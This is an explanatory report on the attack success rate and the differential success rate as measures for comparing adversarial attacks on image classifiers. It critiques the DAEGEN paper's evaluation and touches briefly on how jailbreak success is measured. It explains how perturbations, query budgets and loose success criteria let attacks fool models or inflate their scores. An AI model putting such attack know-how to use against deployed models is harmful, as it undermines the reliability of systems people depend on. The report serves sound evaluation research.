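# Attack success rate and its limits in comparing adversarial attacks

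## What is an attack success rate, and what is it used for?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of counted cases in which an attack on a machine-learning model achieves its stated goal. If an attack alters 1,000 photographs and an image classifier then mislabels 850 of them, the rate is 85%. Papers that introduce a new attack often lead with this figure and compare it with a lower one for an older attack.

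These attacks rely on *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets them wrong. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by moving its values up or down by 0.007. On the scale used inside GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the change to the image unnoticeable.

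The unaltered panda image is the *seed input*, written x. The pattern added to it is the *perturbation*, δ, and the altered image is x′ = x + δ. The size of a perturbation is often measured by the *L2 distance*, the Euclidean distance between x and x′, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white gives an L2 distance of 1.0. Shifting every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 gives 2.8 (0.1 times the square root of 784). Another common distance, L∞, is the largest change to any one pixel. It is 1.0 for the first perturbation and 0.1 for the second, so it ranks them in the opposite order.

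Attackers also differ in what they can see of the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a *white-box* attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The panda attack is white-box because it computes its pattern from the model's internal gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but can often *query* it, which means sending it an input and reading the output. Some models return a probability for every class, while others return only the winning label, which makes them harder to attack.

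The attacker's goal can also change the success rate greatly. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed one pixel per image, with access only to the model's output probabilities. They took 500 small photographs from a ten-class dataset and tried to push each one into each of the nine wrong classes. On the first of their three networks, 68.71% of the images ended up in at least one wrong class, and an image could be pushed into 1.9 wrong classes on average. Those runs have a success rate of about 69% if counted as untargeted attacks, but only about 21% (1.9 out of 9) if counted as targeted attacks, one for each pair of image and class.

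### The formula, with and without a budget

In its simplest form, the attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attempts, expressed as a percentage. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines it this way, though the OECD does not vet the catalogue's entries. The definition does not specify what counts as a success or an attempt.

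For image attacks, researchers usually settle part of the first question by setting a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change that still counts as a valid attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a small enough change should leave the image's true class the same, so a new answer from the model must be a mistake. Without a limit, the attacker could paste a photograph of a gibbon over the panda, and "gibbon" would be the correct answer.

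With a budget, the rate becomes a function of ε. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares attacks under common conditions, define it in this way. For each input x, let d(x) be the size of the perturbation with which the attack made the model err. Then, over N inputs,

ASR(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε) / N

This is the share of inputs for which the attack finds an error at distance ε or less.

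Suppose there are five images. The model mislabels the first one without any change, so its distance is 0. The attack finds errors on the next three at distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and finds none on the fifth. ASR(0.5) is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and ASR(1) is 80%. ASR(0) is 20%, which is the model's error rate on the unmodified images.

The model still labels two of the five images correctly under attack at ε = 0.5, so its accuracy under attack (also called *robust accuracy*) is 40%, or 1 − ASR(0.5). Robust accuracy always equals 1 − ASR when the attack is untargeted and every input counts towards the rate, because each input then either yields an error within the budget or does not. At ε = 0, it is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, called *clean accuracy*.

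The identity fails once the denominator changes. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compute the success rate of an untargeted attack only over inputs that the model classified correctly to begin with. In the five-image example that removes the first image and leaves 2 successes out of 4. The rate is now 50% while accuracy under attack is still 40%. As long as the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the general relation is

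ASR = 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy)

and here 1 − 0.4/0.8 gives the 50%. Targeted attacks break the identity for a different reason. If the attacker wanted "gibbon" and the model answers "teapot", accuracy falls but the attack has failed.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

Attack algorithms come in two families, and the success rate fits one of them much better than the other.

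A *fixed-budget attack* takes ε as given and seeks an error inside it. In practice it searches among all images within distance ε of the seed for the one that maximises the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each input the outcome is a yes or a no, and the share of yeses is the success rate at that ε. A *minimum-norm attack* turns the problem around. It looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with no upper limit:

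minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model mislabelling x + δ

Its outcome for each input is a distance. As Dong and colleagues note, neither problem can normally be solved exactly, so real attacks of both kinds approximate the solution.

The distances from a minimum-norm attack give the whole curve of ASR against ε, because one can pick any ε afterwards and count the distances at or below it. A single run of a fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve. To get the rest, Dong and colleagues search on each input for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, which requires running it repeatedly.

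A success rate alone, however, means very little for a minimum-norm attack. With no limit on the change, a working attack should eventually reach 100%, so Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to report distortion rather than success rate for unbounded attacks. Papers that propose minimum-norm attacks tend to report the mean or median distance. The median is the budget at which half the attacks have succeeded (0.4 in the five-image example, if the failure counts as an infinite distance).

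So papers on the two families often have different headline numbers, and a reader cannot convert one into the other. Suppose one paper reports 60% success at ε = 0.5 and another reports a median distance of 0.4. The second attack reaches 50% success at 0.4, so its rate at 0.5 is at least 50%, but we can't tell from the median whether it is 52% or 90%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes these as incompatible success criteria that hinder meaningful comparison, which seems right even if both papers attacked the same model.

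### Judging a model and ranking attacks

An attack success rate describes how well one attack works against one model. Researchers can use these rates to compare models under the same attack, or to compare attacks on the same model.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the attack success rate to compare models. At a budget of 0.25, their attack gave one kind of network an error rate of 89.4% on images of handwritten digits. A network of the same kind trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 17.9%. Leaderboards compare models on a larger scale. RobustBench, a widely used benchmark of robust models, ranks its entries by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks.

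A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attacks are weak. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that high robust accuracy can come from either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that testing with a fixed set of attacks cannot show which. The classic example is defensive distillation, a method of retraining a network to make attacks fail. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built new attacks that succeeded on the distilled networks 100% of the time. The 0.5% was an accurate measure of how often the old attacks succeeded, but it was almost useless as a measure of the model's robustness.

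The quantity of interest is the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation within ε causes the model to make an error. An attack may fail to find such a perturbation even when one exists, so its success rate on a test set (counting every input) is at most that share. Scionis and colleagues make the same point in terms of distance, noting that any distance an attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum.

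When the success rate is used to rank attacks, an attack's weakness is no longer a problem, because it is what we are trying to measure. The rest of this report is about this second use. It includes the *differential success rate* from *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior and colleagues, 2020), which counts a success when two models for the same task disagree about an altered input. Ranking requires everything except the attack to stay the same, and often it does not. Cinà and colleagues complain that each new attack beats its predecessors in its own experimental set-up, with different target models, measures of success and numbers of passes through the model.

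### Estimates and estimands

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful explanation so far of how much has to stay the same, and why. The paper is about jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse, but its core argument does not depend on the kind of model.

They start from a medical trial in which 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. Doctors care about whether this difference holds for patients who were not in the trial. If the 65% had been measured after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients took part.

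In statistical language the observed 0.65 is an *estimate*, and the true quantity that it is meant to estimate is the *estimand*. For an attack on an image classifier, one could write the estimand as

α = the probability that the attack, with the stated access and query budget, causes the stated kind of error within ε on an image drawn from the stated population

The measured success rate is an estimate, based on the images tested, of α, the attack's true success rate under stated conditions. If two papers state different conditions, their measured rates estimate different things. When someone reports that attack A scored 65% and attack B 40%, the percentages are only evidence about the two α's, which are what matter for the comparison.

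Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the estimands to be comparable, so that comparing them would make sense even if both were known exactly. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails this condition. So does comparing a targeted rate with an untargeted one, or a rate at ε = 0.5 with a rate at ε = 1, to conclude that one attack is more effective. Collecting more images does not help, because more data only brings each rate closer to its own estimand.

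Coherence also concerns whether the estimand captures what people mean by "better". Three-year survival, for example, leaves out a treatment's side effects and cost. An attack's α can likewise leave out how many queries the attack used or how visible the change was. A higher α then supports little more than the claim that the attack succeeds more often under these conditions.

The second condition is *measurement validity*, which requires each rate to measure its estimand. With language models, validity often fails because of the judge (the rule, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded). Success is easy to judge for a classifier with known labels, but validity can fail there too. When Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations, they found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave markedly different results. They also observe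 that many implementations return the last altered image of the search, which need not be the best one. An attack might find a misclassified image within the budget, move away from it, and be recorded as a failure. In such cases the rate measures a particular implementation, although the paper reporting it makes a claim about the attack method.

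## How is the differential success rate defined, and what does it count?

The differential success rate (DSR) is the share of seed inputs from which a tool produces an input that two models disagree on, averaged over pairs of models. In *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, Matos Júnior and colleagues use it to compare their tool, DAEGEN, with four earlier ones. Measuring an ordinary success rate requires one model and a way to tell when it is wrong. The DSR instead compares two models that do the same task, so nobody has to know the right answer.

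An altered input that splits the two models is a *difference-inducing adversarial example* (DIAE). For two models m₁ and m₂ and a seed x, let t(m₁, m₂, x) be 1 if the tool t finds a DIAE and 0 if it does not. Over a set X₀ of seeds,

DSR(t, m₁, m₂) = (1 / |X₀|) × the sum of t(m₁, m₂, x) over all x in X₀

The overall DSR is the unweighted mean of this figure over all pairs of models. For example, pairs that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give an overall DSR of 0.7, although no pair scores 0.7. A seed adds at most 1 to the sum, no matter how many DIAEs the tool can make from it.

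A high DSR is a good result for the attacker in the DAEGEN paper, but three other papers use the abbreviation for measures where a high value is good for the defender. *TERM* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, uses DSR to mean *defence success rate*, the percentage of adversarial prompts whose harmful aim the defence blocked, as judged by a language model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) uses the same term for the share of malicious commands that a defence stops before an AI agent runs them. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), DSR means *detection success rate*.

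### How DAEGEN searches

DAEGEN is a black-box tool. It sends images to both models and reads each model's top label and the probability that goes with it. It looks for a DIAE by *hill climbing*, a simple search that keeps a change only if the change raises a score:

1. Pick one pixel at random and give it a random new value.
2. Send the new image to both models and compute its score.
3. Keep the new image if the score went up, and otherwise return to the previous one.
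4. Repeat until the models disagree or the query budget runs out.

The score of an altered image x′ is

Ω(x, x′) = |f₁(x′) − f₂(x′)| − c · ‖x′ − x‖

The first term is the difference between the two models' outputs. The second is the L2 distance from the seed, weighted by a constant c.

Suppose the outputs differ by 0.30 and the image is at distance 2.0 from the seed. A new pixel value would raise the difference to 0.34 and the distance to 2.5. With c = 0.1, the score would drop from 0.10 to 0.09, so DAEGEN would reject the change. With c = 0.01, the score would rise from 0.28 to 0.315, so DAEGEN would keep it. With c = 0, distance has no effect, and Matos Júnior and colleagues offer this setting for users who do not need the altered image to stay close to the seed.

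So the search penalizes distance but does not limit it. The paper's formal problem statement includes a perturbation budget ε, but the printed algorithm never checks one. An image far from its seed still counts as a full success if the models disagree on it, so DAEGEN's DSR is more like the success rate of an unbounded attack than like ASR(ε).

An image can also score high without counting as a success. If two models both answer "duck", one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.5, the difference of 0.4 raises the score, but the image is not a DIAE because the labels match.

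### Scoring tools that attack one model

Two of the older tools, SimBA and TREMBA, attack a single model and so cannot aim for a DIAE. SimBA repeatedly picks a small pattern from a fixed set and adds it to the image or subtracts it. TREMBA first learns, from a model the attacker already has, which kinds of change tend to work, then searches among those changes for one that fools the target.

Matos Júnior and colleagues computed a DSR for these tools by running each one against one model, a, and sending the resulting image to a second model, b. The image counts as a success if b's output differs from a's. The order of the models now matters. SimBA scored 0.835 when it made its images against MobilenetV2 and they were checked on VGG19 (both are image classifiers), but 0.628 when the two models were swapped.

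DAEGEN queries both models at every step and stops when their labels differ. SimBA queries only model a and stops as soon as a misclassifies the input. Matos Júnior and colleagues acknowledge that, although they did their best to make the evaluation fair, tools like SimBA were not designed to find inputs on which two models disagree.

A third tool, DLFuzz, fits the definition even less well. It takes one model and reports a success when the altered image changes that model's label. The paper groups DLFuzz with the differential tools and gives it a DSR for each of three models, without describing any check on a second model. Those figures are probably ordinary untargeted success rates.

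### Four seeds and two models

The table shows an invented attack on four seeds, with two models A and B. Each seed's true label is in the first column.

| Seed | A and B on the seed | A and B on the altered image | Counts towards DSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| panda | panda, panda | gibbon, panda | 1 |
| teapot | teapot, teapot | vase, vase | 0 |
| duck | duck, duck | duck, duck | 0 |
| bus | bus, truck | bus, truck | 1 |

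The DSR is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The altered teapot scores 0 even though it fooled both models, which many attackers would call the best result in the table. The duck, on which the attack had no effect, also scores 0. The attack had no effect on the bus either, but the bus scores 1 because the models already disagreed about it. The untargeted success rate against model A also happens to be 50%, but its two successes are the panda and the teapot.

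The paper is ambiguous about whether the bus should count. Its printed condition for a successful attack is m₁(x) ≠ m₂(x), where x is the seed. Taken literally, this condition would count only the bus, and the score would be the same whatever the tool did. The formal statement of DAEGEN's search problem uses another condition, which compares the first model's label for the seed with the second model's label for the altered image. That would count the teapot and the bus but not the panda.

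Matos Júnior and colleagues cannot have meant either. They explain in words that they compare the two models' outputs on the altered image, and the table follows that explanation. The explanation does not settle whether they allowed seeds like the bus. If they did, a tool that returned every image unchanged would have a DSR above zero.

Matos Júnior and colleagues ran DAEGEN, SimBA and TREMBA on the same 100 images, so the score for each pair of models should be a multiple of 0.01. But the published scores include 0.988 and 0.445, which hints that the counting was less simple than the formula. Perhaps the researchers dropped images that the models got wrong or disagreed on before the attacks, which would be sensible, but they don't describe doing so.

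### Disagreement and error

If every image has exactly one right label, at least one model is wrong whenever the models disagree. The DSR is therefore a lower bound on the share of altered images that at least one model gets wrong. In the table, that share is 75% (every image except the duck).

The DSR does not show which model erred. It counts an image in full when model B mislabels it and model A labels it correctly, even though that image does not help someone who wants to fool A. Matos Júnior and colleagues report that some of DAEGEN's images fooled both models and others fooled only one.

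One can work out how loosely the DSR and the ordinary success rate are connected. Let e_A and e_B be the shares of altered images that A and B get wrong. Then

|e_A − e_B| ≤ DSR ≤ min(1, e_A + e_B)

The models must disagree whenever exactly one of them errs, and they agree whenever both are correct. The rate of disagreement therefore lies between the rate at which exactly one errs and the rate at which at least one errs.

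Suppose an attack makes model A err on 90% of the images and model B on none. Its DSR is exactly 90%. Most people would call a second attack stronger if it fooled A on 90% of the images and B on 85%. Yet its DSR could be as low as 5%, if the two models make the same mistakes, or as high as 100%, if they make different ones.

### When an attack transfers well

*Transferability* is the tendency of an input designed to fool one model to also fool another. Matos Júnior and colleagues describe a DIAE as a point-wise failure of transferability, meaning that the particular input fails to transfer. A tool whose images lead both models to the same wrong label therefore gets a lower DSR than a tool whose images fool only the model it attacked.

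TREMBA relies on transfer, and its scores look as if it paid for this. Here are the DSRs for images made against VGG16 and then checked on four other classifiers:

| Tool | Densenet121 | MobilenetV2 | ResNet34 | VGG19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREMBA | 0.807 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.486 |
| SimBA | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.731 |

VGG16 and VGG19 are versions of the same design, with 16 and 19 layers. When images were made against VGG19 and checked on VGG16, TREMBA scored 0.445, far below its 0.704 to 0.883 on the other three classifiers. SimBA scored 0.613 on VGG16, only slightly below its 0.628 to 0.649 on the other three.

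Transfer is the most likely explanation. TREMBA was almost certainly fooling VGG16, because VGG16 and MobilenetV2 disagreed on nine out of ten of its images. VGG19 gave the same answer as VGG16 about half the time, presumably because it made the same mistake. SimBA does not depend on transfer in this way, and its score for images made against VGG16 does not drop on VGG19.

This is an inference, because the paper does not give the rate at which either tool fooled the model it was attacking, or the number of cases in which the two VGG networks agreed on a wrong label. If it is right, the comparison penalised TREMBA for something its designers wanted. Excluding the two VGG scores would raise TREMBA's average modestly, from 0.769 to 0.803.

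### Why software testers count disagreements

Counting disagreements makes more sense in software testing, where the idea comes from. To find a bug, a tester needs a *test oracle*, a reference for the correct output, and often there isn't one. *Differential testing* instead runs several programs that should do the same thing on the same input and compares their outputs. For example, if two C compilers turn the same source code into programs that behave differently, one of the compilers may well have a bug. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this method a *pseudo-oracle*.

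Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied differential testing to neural networks in *DeepXplore*, which *RobOT* (2021) lists as the first testing work for deep networks. They did so because labels are hard to obtain. They point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it, and that running thousands of files in isolation is slow. Differential testing can find likely errors without labels. If one self-driving system turns left and the others turn right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong.

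Differential testing also allows larger changes to an image. When a tester has only one model and visibly alters an image, someone must check that the original label still applies. Pei and colleagues could darken whole images or cover parts of them with black rectangles, then use the other models' outputs to detect mistakes. A hard limit on distance from the original image matters less for this kind of testing than for studying invisible perturbations.

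DeepXplore's procedure also resolves the bus example. It starts the search only from seeds that all the models label the same way, so the change to the seed caused every disagreement it reports.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore cannot produce a test case when all the models make the same mistake. They do not think this matters much in practice, because developers build and train most networks independently. That seems reasonable for ordinary bugs, but less so when researchers use the DSR to rank attacks, because an attack may exploit what independently trained networks have in common.

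The DSR also depends on how similar the models are. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small digit classifier and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find a first disagreement with the original, averaged over 100 seeds. The original had 60,000 training images. The search took 257 steps when a variant's training set differed by 10,000 images and 616 when it differed by 100. When it differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. The same tool with the same budget could thus have a DSR near zero on one pair of models and a high one on another. DAEGEN also had its lowest score, 0.977, on the two VGG networks.

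Pei and colleagues warn that a tool that only maximises the number of disagreements may keep exposing the same underlying fault, so they consider that number an insufficient goal even for testing. They designed DeepXplore to also activate as many of a network's neurons as possible, hoping to reach different parts of what the network has learned.

### When do two steering angles disagree?

Matos Júnior and colleagues also report a DSR on driving images, for networks that output a steering angle rather than a label. An angle is a continuous number, so two networks will almost never produce exactly the same one. In the paper's own example, both networks steer about 0.19 degrees to the right on the seed image, and according to a note, the angles differ beyond the two decimals shown. If any difference counted as a disagreement, the models would disagree on nearly every image before any attack,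 and a tool that did nothing would score close to 100%.

A DSR for steering therefore needs a threshold, and the paper does not state one. Other researchers have set theirs in different ways. *DeepRoad* (2018) tests driving networks by changing the weather in road images, and counts an answer as inconsistent only if the steering angle changes by more than a set error bound. For its attacks, *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) divides the angles into "left", "straight" and "right". The cut-off is 0.15 on a scale that divides the original angles by 25, or about 3.75 degrees, which puts 70% of the images in "straight". In *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman describes a pair of driving systems that call on a human supervisor when their disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold. This threshold is explicitly a trade-off between the amount of human supervision and the number of errors that get through.

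The choice of threshold can decide whether an attack succeeded. On the altered image in the DAEGEN example, the two angles differ by 0.21, which counts as a success with a threshold of 0.1 and a failure with 0.25. Matos Júnior and colleagues call this difference considerable, but if the unit is degrees, it is a small fraction of the 3.75-degree cut-off.

The argument that a disagreement must contain an error is also weaker for steering, since two slightly different angles can both be safe. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the best angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and that even if it were known, it would be hard to fix in advance how large a deviation counts as wrong. It proposes checking whether a run of inaccurate predictions eventually makes the car misbehave. DAEGEN has a perfect DSR on the driving images, but without a threshold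 we cannot tell how much disagreement that required.

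## Why does a tool that always succeeds come out on top?

DAEGEN has a DSR of 1.0 on both the driving images and the handwritten digits. On photographs it scores 0.992, far ahead of the other tools. Because 1.0 is the maximum, another tool can equal that score but never beat it, even if it makes smaller changes or needs fewer queries.

### Every success has the same weight

An attack success rate is the mean of ones for successes and zeros for failures, so with 100 seeds each success adds 0.01. Suppose tool P succeeds on 99 of the 100 seeds with an average L2 distance of 1, and tool Q succeeds on all 100 with an average distance of 20. Q ranks first, by 1.00 to 0.99. Halving the size of P's changes would not affect its score. P can only tie with Q by succeeding on the last seed, and how much it distorts that image doesn't matter.

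The rate also doesn't measure how bad the model's mistake is. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) criticises the rate, which it calls the "fooling rate", for this reason. About 12% of the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are kinds of dog. An attack gets the same credit for making a classifier confuse two breeds as for making it mistake a dog for a teapot.

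### More room means a higher rate

A success rate should never fall when the attacker gets a larger perturbation budget. Every image within distance 0.5 of the seed is also within distance 1, so any error the attack could reach under the smaller budget is still there under the larger one. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a drop in success rate as the budget grows as a sign that the attack is probably flawed.

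The same is true of the *query budget*, the largest number of times an attack may ask the model for an output on one seed. If a tool stops at its first success on a seed, raising the budget from 1,000 queries to 10,000 keeps every success it already had and may add successes on other seeds.

A large query budget can make even a poor search look excellent. If a search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success at each query, independent of earlier queries, its chance of success within q queries is 1 − 0.999^q, which is 63% for 1,000 queries, 99.3% for 5,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. Real searches don't fit this formula exactly, because each step builds on earlier ones and some seeds are much harder than others. But a tool that looks mediocre at 1,000 queries may still look nearly perfect at 10,000.

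Results in *Square Attack* (2019) show how a larger perturbation budget narrows the gap between attacks' success rates. The paper introduces a black-box attack that randomly alters square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help. It compares this attack with SimBA and with Bandits, which estimates the model's gradients from queries. The target was a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, and each attack had 10,000 queries per image. The table converts the published accuracies into success rates that count every image.

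| Attack | L2 limit 2.0 | L2 limit 2.5 | L2 limit 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimBA | 12.4% | 24.2% | 41.9% |
| Bandits | 19.9% | 67.6% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack | 83.3% | 97.6% | 99.4% |

The Square Attack leads Bandits by 63 percentage points at the smallest limit, by 30 at the middle one and by 12 at the largest. A reader who saw only the result at the largest limit would think the two attacks were fairly close. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls comparisons at a single point unreliable and finds that most studies use them.

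### How an attack can reach 100%

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with no limit on how much it changes each seed can reach a 100% success rate by turning the seed into a real example of another class.

For handwritten digits, this does not take a very large change. MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, consists of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. So at ε = 9, an attacker could replace each digit with that most similar image and be counted as successful on at least half of them, even against a classifier that never makes a mistake.

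They give a similar example for L∞. If every pixel may change by 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, which is right for about one digit in ten. The attack therefore has a success rate of about 90% but reveals nothing about the model.

Swapping in a real digit would not raise a DSR if both models recognised the digit. But a DSR without a distance limit is even easier to push to 100%. A tool can do so by finding one image on which the two models disagree and returning it for every seed.

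Finding z can be easy. If the two models disagree on 1% of ordinary images, a tool would have to check about 100 images to find one. Over 100 seeds, that averages about one query to each model per seed, compared with DAEGEN's average of 949.8 on ImageNet. This absurd tool would have a DSR of 100%, at least equal to DAEGEN's, and use far fewer queries. Only the distances would reveal the problem.

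### Ties at the top

Once several attacks reach 100%, the success rate cannot rank them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, introduced ZO-ADMM, a black-box attack that tries both to fool the model and to keep the change small. They ran three versions of it on MNIST, each designed to minimise a different measure of the change. All three had a success rate of 100%:

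| What the attack minimised | Success rate | Pixels changed | L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of changed pixels | 100% | 18.5 | 9.72 |
| Sum of the changes | 100% | 465 | 2.71 |
| L2 distance | 100% | 483 | 1.93 |

The first version is best for altering few pixels and the last is best for keeping the L2 distance small, but the success rate doesn't help in choosing between them.

Attacks can also tie under a distance limit if the limit is loose for the model. *Square Attack* tests seven variants of its attack on ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. All seven have a failure rate of 0.0%, but their average number of queries ranges from 73 to 401. The paper uses these query counts to show which design choices helped.

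### How DAEGEN compared with the other tools

In the first of two sets of experiments, Matos Júnior and colleagues compared DAEGEN with two white-box tools, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, on three MNIST classifiers and three networks that steer a car. They gave DAEGEN up to 50,000 queries per seed. They ran the other two tools according to the published instructions, without changing the code.

They used DeepXplore in three settings, each allowing one kind of change. *Light* changes the brightness of the whole image, *occl* covers one area with a rectangle, and *blackout* adds several tiny black rectangles. DLFuzz could not handle the driving images without changes to its code, so they did not use it on those images.

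In the second set, they compared DAEGEN with SimBA and TREMBA on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, allowing each tool up to 10,000 queries per seed. In both sets, they recorded only the first success on each seed.

| Images | Tool | DSR | Average L2 | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | DAEGEN | 1.0 | 6.691 | 0.4 s |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 0.918 | 2.611 | 5.205 s |
| MNIST | DeepXplore occl | 0.831 | 5.029 | 6.477 s |
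| MNIST | DeepXplore light | 0.732 | 14.034 | 5.573 s |
| MNIST | DeepXplore blackout | 0.624 | 1.041 | 7.321 s |
| Driving | DAEGEN | 1.0 | 7.082 | 4.939 s |
| Driving | DeepXplore occl | 0.927 | 60.680 | 8.683 s |
| Driving | DeepXplore light | 0.366 | 90.055 | 11.006 s |
| Driving | DeepXplore blackout | 0.070 | 25.765 | 9.271 s |
| ImageNet | DAEGEN | 0.992 | 5.900 | 949.8 queries |
| ImageNet | TREMBA | 0.769 | 11.221 | 424.1 queries |
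| ImageNet | SimBA | 0.731 | 3.147 | 559.0 queries |

(The paper's own table labels the last three rows MNIST, but its text makes clear that the images came from ImageNet.)

On the driving images, DAEGEN did best on every measure. It succeeded most often, was fastest, and made changes less than a third as large as those of any DeepXplore setting. Apart from the missing threshold for steering angles, the win is convincing, and the success rate is only part of the reason.

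On MNIST, the tools rank differently depending on the measure. DAEGEN succeeded on every seed and was about 13 times as fast as DLFuzz, the next fastest tool. But its average change was 2.6 times as large as DLFuzz's and 6.4 times as large as that of DeepXplore blackout, which had the smallest average change and the lowest success rate.

On ImageNet, DAEGEN ranks first only in success rate. It used more queries than SimBA or TREMBA, and its changes to the images were nearly twice as large as SimBA's, though the paper describes them as only slightly higher. TREMBA used fewer than half as many queries as DAEGEN, but its changes were almost twice as large as DAEGEN's.

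Matos Júnior and colleagues claim in their conclusion that DAEGEN is superior to all of these tools in effectiveness (DSR), precision (a small L2 distance) and efficiency (low time and few queries). The table allows nine comparisons between DAEGEN and another tool or setting. DAEGEN wins all nine on effectiveness, seven on efficiency and five on precision. It wins on all three measures in only four comparisons, all against DeepXplore. The claim holds for the driving images but not for the other two datasets.

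DAEGEN had a DSR of 1.0 on all three steering networks. DeepXplore occl matched it on two of them but scored 0.782 on the third, which lowered its average to 0.927. Someone who tested only the two networks where they tied and reported only the DSR would have called the tools equal, even though the changes made by DeepXplore occl were more than eight times as large as DAEGEN's when averaged over the whole dataset.

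### What a limit would have done

Matos Júnior and colleagues explain why DAEGEN made large changes to MNIST images. The random new pixel values can be far from the old ones, and the search stops at the first success without trying to shrink the change. Their settings also favoured speed over small distances. Longer searches leave more noise in the image, and they found a correlation of about 0.6 between the number of queries and the L2 distance.

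A tool that scores 1.0 instead of 0.95 does so by succeeding on the seeds that need the most queries. DAEGEN's images for those seeds also tend to have the largest changes, so the last successes that made its score perfect were probably among its worst images.

We can estimate how a distance limit would have changed the ranking on MNIST. Assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the size of the published distances suggests. The largest possible L2 distance between two MNIST images is then 28. If a share s of DAEGEN's images lay within distance 3 of their seeds, the average distance could be at most

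3s + 28(1 − s)

This can reach the observed 6.691 only if s is at most 0.852, so with a limit of 3, DAEGEN's DSR would be at most about 85%. It could be that high only if all its other images were as far from their seeds as an image can be. If no image were further than 12 from its seed, the DSR would be at most 59%.

Most of DLFuzz's images had distances between 2.6 and 2.7, so with a limit of 3 it would keep most of its 91.8% success rate and very probably come first. DAEGEN's first place on MNIST therefore depends on having no limit. This doesn't mean that DLFuzz is the better tool, since DAEGEN might do well with settings that favour small changes.

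The tools compared with DAEGEN may also have worked under restrictions that it did not have. DeepXplore could make only one kind of change in each setting, while DAEGEN could give any pixel any value. TREMBA's published results come from attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.05. Matos Júnior and colleagues followed the instructions for reproducing those results, so they may well have kept that limit. If they did, some of TREMBA's failures were due to a limit that DAEGEN did not have.

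### Which limits define a success?

Mahmood and colleagues (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, offer a compact way to spot such mismatches. They describe each paper's definition of success with a *threat vector* of three numbers, each 0 or 1:

W = [w_c, w_q, w_ε]

The first number is 1 if success requires the model to give a wrong label (or the attacker's chosen label, in a targeted attack). The second is 1 if the attack must succeed within a fixed number of queries, and the third is 1 if the altered image must lie within a fixed distance of the seed. A 0 means the paper's definition of success ignores that condition. DAEGEN's score on ImageNet would be [1, 1, 0], with disagreement between two models in place of a wrong label.

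By their coding, the 20 papers use five different definitions:

| Threat vector | What counts as a success | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [1, 0, 1] | Wrong label within a distance limit | 9 |
| [1, 0, 0] | Wrong label | 6 |
| [1, 1, 1] | Wrong label within both limits | 2 |
| [0, 1, 0] | Staying within the query limit | 2 |
| [1, 1, 0] | Wrong label within a query limit | 1 |

The two papers with [0, 1, 0] report the median distance after a fixed number of queries. Mahmood and colleagues object that this does not show how many images fooled the model.

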